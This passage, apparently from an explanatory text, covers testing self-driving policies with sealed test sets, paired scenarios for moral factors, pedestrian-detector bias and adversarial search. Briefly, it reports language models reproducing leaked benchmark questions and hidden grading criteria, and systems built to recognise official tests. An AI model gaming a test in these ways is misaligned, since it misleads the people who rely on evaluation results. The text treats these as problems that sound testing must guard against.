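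Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to controlled tests in simulation. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. It may not even be necessary, since a car trained on real streets might fail in CARLA because the graphics differ from what its cameras normally record. The tested models also learned from a simulator with few kinds of obstacle, while a robotaxi company has far more varied recordings. The 22.8 per cent fall is therefore not an estimate for commercial cars, but it does show that a policy can do well on familiar scenarios while relying on cues that a small change removes.

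### How a test set wears out

A held-out set stops being held out once it influences development. Fail2Drive came out in April 2026, and by November *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had used 68 of its 200 routes to improve a system that coordinates driving models with hand-written skills. AI coding agents studied records of the system's drives and rewrote parts of the code, while the networks' weights stayed fixed. One model, AutoMoT, completed 64 per cent of the routes alone, 82 per cent with the system before this revision, and 89 per cent after it.

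The revision seems to have improved the driving in general. On Longest6, a set of routes that the team never used for development, AutoMoT's driving score rose from 44 to 52. On the 132 Fail2Drive routes left out of development, the final system succeeded on 94.7 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for AutoMoT alone. But the benchmark has only 17 new classes, and most of them probably appeared both in the 68 routes used for development and in the 132 left out. So although the 94.7 per cent is good evidence that the system can handle new routes, it is weak evidence that it can handle new classes.

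Huang and colleagues reported which routes they had used and gave separate results for the others. *AutoAgent0* likewise gives results for 160 routes that its developers had not used for calibration. Without this information, a reader could mistake the 89 per cent figure for performance on scenarios that the developers had never seen.

Choosing the version with the highest score can inflate that score even when nobody has seen the scenarios. Suppose a sealed test has 1,000 scenarios, and a developer submits 100 versions that would each pass 90 per cent in the long run. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/1000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the highest would average about 92.4 per cent. Versions of the same software share many failures, so the gain would usually be smaller.

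Repeated submissions make a held-out test less reliable when each version depends on the last score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls this adaptive reuse. A statistician can easily correct for 100 versions that the developer fixed in advance. The correction no longer works if the developer keeps every change that raised the score, because changes that helped only by chance accumulate and the software gradually fits the test.

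Published test questions can also leak into the data used to pretrain large models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four language models by letting them continue writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, then wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. It reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in a programming test called HumanEval, and in one case copied a typing error. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. That adjustment may be too harsh, since the model could have solved some of those questions anyway.

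Hidden marking rules can leak too. The same study gave the model Kimi K3.1 Pro a music task whose instructions didn't mention vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model included all four ranges that the hidden test would check. Keeping a driving test's pass marks secret would therefore do little good if someone later published a file containing them.

These results concern language models, but SimLingo and some other driving models are built on pretrained vision-language models. *MMBench-Live* (2026) warns that leaks through either text or images can inflate scores on vision-language tests. Gerstenecker and colleagues nevertheless allow pretraining, because tracing all of a large model's training data is impractical. Their rule makes sense for general knowledge, because a car benefits from having learned from internet photographs what a wheelchair looks like. Pretraining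 is a concern only if the data also included the test scenarios.

### Limiting what each result reveals

A test set wears out more slowly if each result gives away less about it. Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for reusing a held-out set. Developers work freely with a public set but can query the sealed set only through a program. Let *P* be the pass rate of a new version on the public scenarios and *S* its pass rate on the sealed ones. The program returns

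- *P*, if |*P* − *S*| is below a threshold;
- *S* plus random noise, if the difference is larger.

The program also adds noise to the comparison. If the threshold is 3 percentage points, a version that passes 95 per cent of the public scenarios and 94 per cent of the sealed ones gets the answer "95", from which its developers learn only that the two rates are close. A version with pass rates of 97 and 88 per cent gets an answer near 88. This reveals more about the sealed set, so the keeper limits the number of such answers. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) calculates how accurate the answers remain under such a limit.

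With *n* sealed scenarios, the number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of times a version overfits grows no faster than *n*². This guarantee assumes the scenarios are a random sample from one source. If pedestrians in that source are nearly always at crossings, a policy that slows only at crossings will score similarly on the public and sealed sets, and Thresholdout will confirm its high score. The method also works poorly with deliberately unfamiliar scenarios, because most versions would score much lower on those than on the public set, and nearly every question would use up one of the limited answers.

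A simpler approach is to tell the developer only whether the car passed. Dwork and colleagues show that if a keeper has released *k* bits, the developer can have arrived at no more than 2^*k* different next versions. Five pass-or-fail results therefore allow at most 32. If an unsafe version chosen in advance had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing by luck, the chance that the sixth submission was unsafe and passed by luck would be at most 32 in 10,000. After ten results, the limit would be about 1 in 10.

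*The Ladder* (2015) proposes a similar restriction for machine-learning competitions, whose public leaderboards let entrants tune their models to the test. It also offers a reason why reuse sometimes does little harm, which is that developers learn little about the test set if they check only whether a new version scores well above their previous best.

Limits on test attempts are easier to evade with several identities. The method in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) tolerates many submissions, but the number of test samples it needs for a given accuracy grows with the number of accounts. In vehicle approval, two brands might use the same supplier's driving software. Whoever keeps the test should therefore count attempts for each piece of driving software, whichever company applies.

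### An independent keeper

The developer shouldn't hold the sealed scenarios. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be separate from the data the model learned from and to cover enough of the situations the model will meet. The university's *cross domain guidance* doesn't count a development team's checks during training as independent assessment. Even if a company kept its test files separate, checking the scores every week could gradually make them less useful as a new test.

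An independent keeper would write the scenarios, receive a frozen copy of the software and run the test on its own computers. The scenarios need to be new because software tuned to the manufacturer's scenarios would pass them again. Repeating the manufacturer's scenarios could still catch false or careless reporting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed in April 2026 that confirmatory testing by an authority should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing.

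Keeping a physical test secret is harder, because the car's cameras record it. Unless the keeper controls the car's storage and data connection, the manufacturer can rebuild the scenario from its own recordings. The keeper should treat a scenario as disclosed once a company's car has driven it. Manufacturers can also program a car to recognise an official test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road.

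Rotation helps with both problems. The keeper retires scenarios after a set number of uses, publishes them for developers to train on and replaces them with new ones. *MMBench-Live* similarly describes a regularly renewed benchmark for vision-language models. But scores from different years are hard to compare, because the new scenarios may be easier. To check this, the keeper can run a few unchanged reference policies on both sets. If their scores are three points higher on the new set, it is probably easier.

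### What the manufacturer may know

A manufacturer can fairly expect to know what the law requires before it designs a car, and it can know this without seeing the test. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport ministry, discusses lists of functional scenarios. An authority can publish such a list, along with the morally relevant factors, the direction in which each should change the car's behaviour, and the size of change it expects. It would keep the specific speeds, positions, appearances and combinations secret. For example, a manufacturer would know that its car must slow for a child who may step out from behind an obstacle, but not that the test uses a child in a grey coat behind a skip at dusk.

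The sealed scenarios should stay within the published operational design domain and include only situations that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A lorry blocking the road meets that standard. A wall with a photograph of a road on it is useful in research, but a manufacturer could reasonably object to losing approval over it.

Manufacturers also need a way to contest a failure, because the test itself may be faulty. Bulat and colleagues considered 23 roadside objects for one set of scenarios. Seven passed every check outside the simulator, then tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road once the simulation started. In another set of twelve scenarios, one had a vending machine that fell over in every run before any car arrived. The researchers rejected the seven objects and left that scenario out of their scores, but a manufacturer told only that its car had failed couldn't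 have known to look for such defects.

Scoring rules can also be wrong. When Gerstenecker and colleagues partly covered stop signs with stickers or snow, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6 to 33 per cent. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but it stopped too far from the line for CARLA to count the stop. A manufacturer could argue that this was a minor fault, and an examiner would need the recording to judge.

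After a failure, the keeper should give the manufacturer the recording and the scenario, and let an independent reviewer settle any dispute. The manufacturer can fix the fault and return for a test on new scenarios of the same class. If the failure reveals a danger in cars already on the road, the keeper must disclose it immediately, even if this compromises the test's secrecy.

Disclosing the scenarios a car failed uses them up. If a car fails 30 of 1,000 scenarios and the keeper discloses all 30, the held-out set shrinks by 3 per cent. If ten manufacturers' cars each failed a different 30, one round of testing would use up 300, so the keeper needs a steady supply of new scenarios.

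## How can paired scenarios isolate one factor?

A pass on sealed scenarios shows that a car can handle new scenes, but not which features of those scenes it responded to. To find out, a tester can run one scene twice with a single change. Suppose a car drives past an adult at the kerb at 40 km/h and a child in the same spot at 30 km/h. The street, the light and the parked vans were the same both times, so they can't explain the difference.

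In software testing, a *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how such results must compare. Testers use one when nobody can say what the right output is for either input alone. The alternative is to score every outcome. In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues give an example in which hitting a person scores −2, failing to give way to an ambulance −1 and damaging another car −0.5. They suggest using metamorphic relations when people disagree about such a scoring model or there are too few examples to build one.

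Some relations require a change in behaviour and others forbid one. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes both kinds. One requires a car to slow down when day changes to night. Another requires a car that is avoiding an obstacle to keep steering the same way when the tester adds more road users. The second relation makes sense only if the new road users stay out of the way, since the car should steer differently if a pedestrian is standing where it was about to swerve.

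### Running a pair

1. The tester picks a scene in which the factor should matter and the car still has room to respond.
2. The tester copies the scene and changes one feature, leaving the road, weather, traffic and the car's starting speed and position as they were. (Fail2Drive's pairs change the whole situation, so they can't isolate a factor.)
3. The same software drives both versions several times.
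4. The tester measures the same quantity in every run, such as the car's speed ten metres before the kerb.
5. The tester compares the difference with a limit fixed beforehand, which is δ for a morally relevant factor and ε for an irrelevant one.

The repeats in step 3 are necessary because CARLA runs aren't exactly repeatable. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) found that this potentially affected a third of its driving scenarios.

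The car's own actions can also make the two versions differ. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out at a time that depends on the approaching car's speed, and Gerstenecker and colleagues found that early braking delayed it. A car that slows sooner for a child than for an adult may therefore meet different traffic a few seconds later. The tester can trigger such events at fixed times, or compare only the first path the car plans, before its actions have changed the scene.

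### Two bad policies

A policy can easily satisfy each kind of relation on its own. The table gives illustrative speeds, in km/h, at which three policies pass a person at the kerb.

| Policy | Adult, grey coat | Child, grey coat | Adult, red coat | Child, red coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always crawls | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slows for anything unusual | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Tracks vulnerability | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

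With δ at 5 km/h and ε at 1 km/h, the crawling policy passes every stability test, since nothing changes its speed, but it fails the test that requires a difference between child and adult. The second policy passes that test because it slows by 10 km/h for the child in either coat, but it fails on stability because it slows just as much for a red coat. Only the third policy passes both kinds of test.

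### Four moral relations

In *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this method to moral decisions. They drew four principles from the Moral Machine, the German commission's rules and two theories of human values, and wrote a relation for each. In these relations, *s* is a scenario and π(*s*) is the resulting drive.

| Principle | Relation | In words |
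|---|---|---|
| Treat individuals equally | *r*(*s*₁) = *r*(*s*₂) and *p*(*s*₁) ≠ *p*(*s*₂) → π(*s*₁) = π(*s*₂) | If two scenes differ only in protected attributes, such as gender, age, skin tone or height, the car drives identically |
| Put human life before animal life | *c*(*s*) = (human, pet) → Pr[hit human] < Pr[hit pet] | With both present, the car is less likely to hit the human |
| Minimise casualties | *l*₁(*s*) < *l*₂(*s*) → Cas(π(*s*)) ≤ *l*₁(*s*) | Casualties don't exceed the number of people in the emptier lane |
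| Consider traffic rules | *v*₁(*s*) true and *v*₂(*s*) false → Pr₁[hit human] > Pr₂[hit human] | If only the people in lane 1 are breaking the rules, the car is more likely to hit someone there |

Their program takes a scenario from an existing pool and alters one attribute in the relations, for example by replacing a man with a woman. It runs both versions in a simulator and checks whether the relation holds. It records any violation as a moral issue, and otherwise uses the results to guide the next alteration.

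In one test, a woman stood on a crossing in front of the car and a girl stood in the lane to the left. Tang and colleagues started the car at a high speed, such as 100 km/h, so that it couldn't avoid a collision. The car tended to hit the girl instead of the woman. In another test, with a pedestrian and a boar on the crossing, the car hit the pedestrian.

These cases illustrate the method but provide little evidence about self-driving cars. They used the VTD simulator's built-in driver, and the paper gives no failure rates. The first result may have nothing to do with age, because the woman was straight ahead and the girl was to one side. A driver that swerves left around any obstacle would have done the same. Swapping their positions would separate the two explanations, but the paper describes no such run.

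The speed also removes the decision that matters most in ordinary driving, which is when to slow down. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 69 metres to stop, assuming a half-second reaction and braking at 7 metres per second squared. A good policy would have slowed long before a crossing with people on it, but this test doesn't allow that.

A related problem is that the formulas fail a car that stops in time. The car hits neither the human nor the pet, so both probabilities are zero, but the second relation requires one to be less than the other. The car fails the fourth relation for the same reason. Tang and colleagues had unavoidable collisions in mind, but they stated the relations for every scenario.

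The fourth relation also requires cars to shift danger towards rule-breakers to pass, which remains disputed. Tang and colleagues support it by citing a survey in which a car could go straight and hit a girl crossing on red, or swerve and hit an elderly woman crossing on green. Eighty-six per cent of respondents preferred going straight. But the options differ in who is obeying the law, the pedestrians' ages and whether the car swerves. The survey can't show which of these differences influenced respondents, a problem that paired scenarios are meant to solve.

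### When equal treatment is wrong

The fairness relation would forbid extra care for children because it lists age as a protected attribute and requires identical driving in all scenarios. The German commission's ban on distinguishing people by age, however, concerned unavoidable accidents. In ordinary driving, German road law, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires drivers to avoid endangering children, older people and people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake.

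In *VLM-VPI*, Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) deliberately build such care into a system that uses language models to judge whether a pedestrian will give way and whether the person is a child, an adult or a senior. Emergency control begins at 9.35 metres for an adult, 1.2 times that distance for a senior and 1.4 times for a child. Simulated conflicts with children fell from 10 under equal margins to 4 under these margins, and conflicts with seniors fell from 11 to 5. These numbers are small, but the wider margins would count as immoral under the fairness relation however many conflicts they prevented.

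When two scenarios differ only in a pedestrian's gender or skin tone, a tester can still require the car to behave the same in both, within a tolerance ε because simulators are never exact. When they differ only in whether the pedestrian at the kerb is a child or an adult, the tester should instead require the car to be at least δ more cautious around the child.

### Pairs made of words

Written pairs are the easiest to make. For *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,157 descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They removed any mention of personal characteristics, then added one characteristic at a time and asked language models whether the car should stop.

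Qwen-3, a small model, output a decision to stop for 61 per cent of pedestrians described as female and 92 per cent of those with no stated gender. It stopped for 10 per cent of pedestrians described as paralysed, while Llama-3.1 stopped for 95 per cent of them and at least 99.6 per cent of those in every other disability category. GPT-4o, a much larger model, nearly always stopped, and most of the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

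The gender result is a clear failure of stability. The result for paralysed pedestrians is harder to interpret, because the added word may change what the model predicts will happen. Wrongly predicting that a paralysed person can't enter the road is different from giving that person's safety less weight, though either error would be dangerous for someone crossing in a wheelchair. The models only answered a question about a paragraph of text, so the percentages don't measure how any car drives.

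Photographs are harder to pair because, as Yoldas and colleagues note, image collections rarely show the same place in the same conditions with pedestrians who differ only in their personal characteristics. They used a weaker test for models that take images. They kept the images that a model classified as showing a pedestrian who meant to cross and could do so safely only if the car stopped. They then asked the model, in separate questions, whether the car should stop and what the pedestrian was like. Qwen-2.5-VL's answer was to stop for 7 per cent of the people it classified as fair-skinned and for none of those it classified as dark-skinned. These people were in different streets, so the difference may come partly from the scenes. The very low rates for both groups are a more basic fault, since the model had already classified stopping as necessary.

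### Not seeing the child

A car may pass a child too fast because its policy gives her safety no extra weight, or because it failed to detect her in its camera images. Research on pedestrian detectors, the programs that find people in those images, shows that the second explanation is a serious possibility.

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on street photographs containing 19,524 labelled adults and 591 labelled children. On average, the detectors missed 23.75 per cent of the adults and 43.89 per cent of the children. Tang and colleagues describe the rate for children as "20.14% higher", but the difference is 20.14 percentage points. In relative terms, the detectors missed children 85 per cent more often.

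The gap between the miss rates for children and adults was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night, both larger than the overall gap. The averages imply that about 26 per cent of the adults were in night photographs, compared with 12 per cent of the children, so darkness raised the adults' overall miss rate more and hid part of the difference. A paired test avoids this by showing the adult and the child in the same light.

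Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so the figures leave out children half hidden by parked cars.

For skin tone, the average gap was 0.44 points and not statistically significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points. But Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, cite research that found detection was 2.8 per cent less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. The direction of the gap seems to depend on the detector and the photographs, so a tester has to measure it for each system.

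The figures for children are for detectors that were already well established in 2023, not for cars now on the road. Newer work has looked for causes other than age. Khoshkdahan and colleagues examined about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities and found that detectors were worse at finding people with their legs together, with straight arms or seen from the side. They repeated the analysis on only the people who appeared larger, to check that size didn't explain the result. People with their legs together are usually standing still, and people seen from the side are often crossing.

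Miss rates also depend on the confidence threshold for reporting a person. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised this threshold from 0 to 0.75, the share of pedestrians missed rose from 7 to 61 per cent for one detector and from 1 to 11 per cent for the best detector.

A perception fault can look like a moral one. Suppose a policy slows the car from 50 to 30 km/h for anyone it detects. With the average miss rates from Li and colleagues, the car would pass adults at 34.8 km/h on average and children at 38.8 km/h. A tester would see the car pass children faster, even though the policy treats everyone it detects alike. Real cars capture many successive images of a pedestrian and often have lidar too, so the true effect should be smaller.

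### Giving the planner perfect data

To tell the two faults apart, the tester can run each pair twice, once with the normal sensors and once with an exact list of people and objects in their place. The simulator tracks everyone's position, so it can pass this list directly to the planner.

| With sensors | With exact list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The car didn't perceive the person correctly |
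| Fails | Fails | The policy responds wrongly; perception may be at fault too |
| Passes | Fails | The list lacks something the cameras show, or two errors cancelled out |
| Passes | Passes | No fault found in this pair |

A child is in the same danger whichever fault the car has, so approval should depend on the run with sensors. The second run shows engineers what to repair and tests whether the *decision policy* tracks the factor.

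If a planner works from a list of objects, the list has to contain the factor under test. PlanT 2.0, a planner of this kind built by Gerstenecker and colleagues, receives each object's class, outline and speed, but no age. It also receives pedestrians only while they are moving, because in CARLA the planner and the pedestrian could otherwise wait for each other forever. A child standing at the kerb is therefore missing from the list, and so is a standing adult. A pair of scenarios comparing the two would show no difference, but that result wouldn't measure how the planner weighs vulnerability.

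A list can also include people a real car could not see. The planner in *Patronus* (2026) receives a list of everyone within 60 metres, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. If the planner slows beside the truck, it may be responding to that pedestrian's entry on the list, but the test is meant to show whether it allows for the possibility that someone is there. The tester should therefore take anyone hidden from the car's sensors off the list.

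An end-to-end system may have no object list to replace. *VLAN* (2026), a study of navigation models, offers a rougher check by recording both whether a model names the obstacle correctly and whether it avoids it. Two of the weakest models failed at both in more than 60 per cent of trials. If a model names the obstacle correctly but still hits it, the fault is probably in planning. Poor perception may be only part of the cause when a model fails at both. Even a model that writes "child" may not have used that fact to choose its speed.

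### A worked example with a cyclist

In the pairs so far, a factor is either present or absent. A graded test changes it in steps, to see whether the response grows with the risk. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) defines risk as *R* = *P* × *H*, where *P* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two road users,

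*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ)),

where Δ*v* is the change in speed in the crash and the other terms come from earlier empirical work. A tester can raise the expected harm by raising either *P* or *H*. The easier one to change alone is *P*.

In this invented example, a car using an exact object list overtakes a cyclist on eight roads. The cyclist rides straight, weaves 10 cm to each side, or weaves 20 cm to each side. Everything else stays the same, including her average line and speed. The tester measures the room between the car's side and that average line, so the weaving itself doesn't alter the measurement. A rider who weaves 20 cm comes 20 cm closer to the car, so δ is set at 20 cm, the least extra room that keeps the same gap at her nearest point. To check stability, the tester changes the straight rider's jersey colour and allows a difference of 5 cm. The figures are averages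 over several runs, in centimetres.

| Road | Straight | 10 cm weave | 20 cm weave | Straight, new jersey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 162 | 176 | 151 |
| 2 | 128 | 141 | 150 | 126 |
| 3 | 205 | 214 | 222 | 206 |
| 4 | 171 | 188 | 201 | 170 |
| 5 | 142 | 149 | 168 | 144 |
| 6 | 190 | 206 | 219 | 189 |
| 7 | 118 | 127 | 134 | 118 |
| 8 | 168 | 181 | 194 | 169 |

From straight riding to the 20 cm weave, the extra room on the eight roads is 26, 22, 17, 30, 26, 29, 16 and 26 cm. The mean is 24 cm and the standard deviation 5.2 cm. A paired *t*-test asks whether the mean exceeds the required 20 cm by more than chance would explain:

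*t* = (24 − 20) / (5.2/√8) = 2.17.

With eight pairs, a t value above 1.90 is significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test, so the car passes on average. Its response is also graded, since each 10 cm of weave adds 12 cm of room. A policy that added 24 cm for any weave at all would have given the same result at 20 cm and differed only in the middle column.

Pairing removes the variation between roads by comparing each road with itself. Treating the same two columns as if they came from unrelated roads would give a *t* of about 1.6, too low to count as evidence even that the car responds at all, because the roads differ by far more than 24 cm. Overtaking distances in real traffic vary just as much. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports a mean distance of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 33.5 cm over 96 passes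 by drivers in traffic.

The car failed on two roads, which the average doesn't show. It added only 17 cm on road 3 and 16 cm on road 7, but tracking by definition requires enough extra caution in every scene where the factor matters. Road 7 is more worrying because the car was already closest to the cyclist there. The tester should therefore report results for each road and run more repeats on roads 3 and 7.

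For the jersey, the tester instead checks that the plausible range for the mean difference lies inside the tolerance. Here the range is −0.8 to 1.0 cm, well within the tolerance of 5 cm either way. Failing to find a significant difference wouldn't show that there is none, since a test with very few runs would rarely find one. The largest difference on any single road is 2 cm, so large differences in opposite directions haven't cancelled out.

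A paired test also can't show whether the car leaves enough room. On road 7, it passes the cyclist at 118 cm. Several jurisdictions set a legal minimum of about 152 cm, although a third of the human drivers in the 96 passes went closer than that. A policy could add the right amount of room for every weave and still pass everyone dangerously close, so the tester also needs a minimum distance.

For a yes-or-no result, such as whether the car stopped, only the pairs whose two results differ carry information about the factor's effect. If the car stopped for only the first person in *b* pairs and only the second in *c* pairs, McNemar's test uses *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. Splits of 32 to 0 and 95 to 63 both mean the car stopped for the first person 32 more times, but *z* is 5.7 for the first split and 2.5 for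 the second.

Testing many factors produces false alarms. If a tester checks 20 irrelevant features at the 5 per cent level, on average one will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.25 per cent in this case. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026), several changes of skin tone seemed to affect the models' predictions, but nearly all of the significant results disappeared after this correction. According to the paper, the models could still be biased, because unrealistic images could have hidden a real effect.

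Before using such a test on a new car, the tester can try it on planners whose treatment of risk is known. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes one that distributes risk among all road users, one that minimises only its own car's risk and one that ignores risk. If the test can't distinguish the planner that distributes risk from the one that ignores it, the scenes or the measurement need to be improved.

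Testers need to measure what a planner does, because its rules may not show how it behaves. For example, Pu and colleagues' design calls for gentle braking when a child is about 20 to 26 metres away. But the system estimates a pedestrian's age only within 15 metres, so it can't apply that rule when it first approaches a child.

### Age, height and gait

Changing how much a simulated cyclist weaves can take a single edit to one number, but replacing an adult with a child also changes height, leg length, walking speed, gait and perhaps clothes. If the car then slows down, any of these differences could be the reason. The simulator's only child figure might also wear a rucksack, which would bring back the shortcut the pair was supposed to rule out.

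The tester can partly separate these features with intermediate figures, such as a short adult. Suppose a car passes a 180 cm adult at 40 km/h, a 145 cm adult at 34 km/h and a 145 cm child at 30 km/h. Height accounts for 6 km/h of the 10 km/h difference between the tall adult and the child. The other 4 km/h come from something else about the child, and the tester can check whether it is gait by giving the short adult the child's way of walking. The car's response to an unrealistic combination, such as a six-year-old who is 180 cm tall, would reveal little because the car will never meet anyone like that.

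A car should respond to some of these features whatever the person's age. A short person is harder to see behind a parked car, and a slow walker spends longer in the road. A car that slows for these reasons is responding to risk, even if it does not represent age. If the tester holds height and gait fixed, the test removes part of what makes a child vulnerable, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the car does not respond to children.

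The tester can report both comparisons. The complete swap of adult for child shows how much more care a child gets, and the matched figures show which features produce the difference. If height explains all of it, the car is slowing for short pedestrians. A short adult then gets more care than she needs, which does little harm, but a tall thirteen-year-old gets none of the extra care a child should get.

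## What can adversarial search find that fixed tests miss?

A pair of scenarios comparing an adult with a child on an open street at noon doesn't show how the car would treat them at dusk between parked vans, and testers can't write every scenario by hand. In an *adversarial search*, a program chooses each new scenario based on how the car behaved in earlier runs.

### How a search works

Most searches look for crashes. The tester lists what the search program may change, such as where a pedestrian starts, when she steps out and where vehicles are parked, and sets limits on each. The program then runs in a loop.

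1. It generates a handful of scenarios within the limits and runs the car through them in a simulator.
2. It scores each run by how close the car came to failing, for example by the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian.
3. It keeps the scenarios with the worst scores and alters them slightly, or combines parts of two.
4. It runs the new scenarios, and continues until it has used up its allowance of simulations.

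The score has to distinguish between runs that didn't end in a crash, or the program has no basis for choosing which scenario to try next. If the gap between the car and the pedestrian shrinks from three metres to one when the pedestrian steps out half a second later, an even later step is worth trying. Random sampling doesn't use such near misses. If one scenario in 10,000 ends in a crash and each simulation takes two minutes, random sampling needs about two weeks of computing, on average, to find a crash.

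The method has roots in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a search for near-collisions in a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. No system can rule out every failure in a complicated environment, so the search looks for the *most likely* path to a failure.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at up to 40 km/h. At each moment, the search controlled how the pedestrians accelerated and how large the errors in the car's sensor readings were. It tried to maximise the total of these rewards:

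- 0 for reaching a collision;
- −log(1 + *M*) for each moment before that, where *M* measures how far the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors depart from what a statistical model expects;
- −10,000 − 1,000*d* if the run ends without a collision, where *d* is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

The last reward steers the search towards collisions, and the middle one steers it towards collisions in which the pedestrian walks normally rather than leaps sideways. The car braked only for pedestrians already in the road, and the search found collisions by exploiting this. Koren and colleagues knew their driving model was unsafe, so their result shows that a search can find this kind of flaw, but not how well it finds flaws that nobody suspects.

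According to *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a method called AdvSim adjusted other vehicles' movements to make a planner fail, but the movements could be unrealistic. Its successor, STRIVE, searched only among movements that were plausible under a model trained on traffic data.

### Failure rates in recent searches

An adversary can also be a neural network that reacts to the car as it drives. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests three driving policies this way in a simple simulator called highway-env. The adversary is another car, with a setting for how aggressively it interferes. The team counted a decision failure when the policy didn't give way to a car with the right of way, such as one that had entered a junction first. The table gives the percentage of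 runs with such a failure.

| Driving policy | Level 1 (mildest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 98 |
| Neural network | 0 | 0 | 44 | 100 | 96 |
| Neural network with memory | 40 | 30 | 32 | 98 | 100 |

From level 3 upwards, the adversary earned a reward for colliding, so the failure rates near 100 per cent may show only that a driver who is trying to crash into someone can usually do so. The mildest levels are more informative, because the network with memory failed there in at least 30 per cent of runs and the others never did. Even a failure rate of zero needs checking against the share of drives completed, because at levels 1 and 2 the network without memory had no collisions but completed only 62 and 46 per cent of its drives.

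Pal and colleagues made their adversary with a diffusion model, which produces traffic by refining random noise into plausible paths. During refinement, their program nudges one chosen car towards cutting in front of the planner's car and then braking. They tested two planners this way in 25 scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving.

| Planner | Score, normal traffic | Score, adversary | At-fault collisions, normal traffic | At-fault collisions, adversary |
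|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing planner | 80.49 | 67.29 | 4% | 23% |
| New planner | 84.65 | 53.96 | 4% | 26% |

The planner with the better score in normal traffic did worse against the adversary. Both planners relied on braking and never steered to avoid a collision. Their collision rates are too close to rank them on 25 scenes. Pal and colleagues chose the scenes by hand, using criteria they had fixed beforehand, and say they can't rule out an unintentional bias.

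Some adversarial searches now also use images closer to what a real car's cameras record. *From Research to Practice* (2026), which reviews testing methods and reports practitioners' views, describes a platform that converts adversarial traffic into realistic camera images and gives them to an end-to-end model. The practitioners were interested in the image generation but worried about the complexity of the whole setup.

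### Searching for a moral failure

Searching for crashes is the wrong way to test whether a car responds to a morally relevant factor. A car might treat children exactly like adults and hit neither, so the search would find nothing. Another car might take great care around children and still hit one who runs out two metres ahead.

The search should look instead for a pair of scenarios that breaks a metamorphic relation, because a relevant change makes too little difference to the car's behaviour or an irrelevant one makes too much. In the notation used to define tracking, *B* is the car's caution, *m*′ calls for more caution than *m*, and *x* is the rest of the scene. The program can score a missing response by

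*F*₁ = δ − [*B*(*m*′, *x*) − *B*(*m*, *x*)],

and an unwanted response by

*F*₂ = |*B*(*m*, *x*) − *B*(*m*, *x*\*)| − ε,

where *x* and *x*\* differ only in an irrelevant factor. A positive score is a failure. To keep the scenes realistic, the program maximises *F* − λ*D*, where *D* measures how far the scene departs from recorded traffic and λ sets how much that counts.

The tester must also restrict *F*₁ to scenes where the factor matters and the car has room to respond. Otherwise the program would soon find scenes where the car is right to ignore the child and report them as failures.

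Suppose a search compares an adult with a child, both standing still at the kerb. It may vary the light and the number of parked cars nearby. δ is 5 km/h, and all the scenes are ordinary enough that *D* is zero. The figures are invented, and speeds are in km/h.

| Round | Parked cars | Light | Speed past adult | Speed past child | *F*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Day | 40 | 30 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | Dusk | 39 | 30 | −4 |
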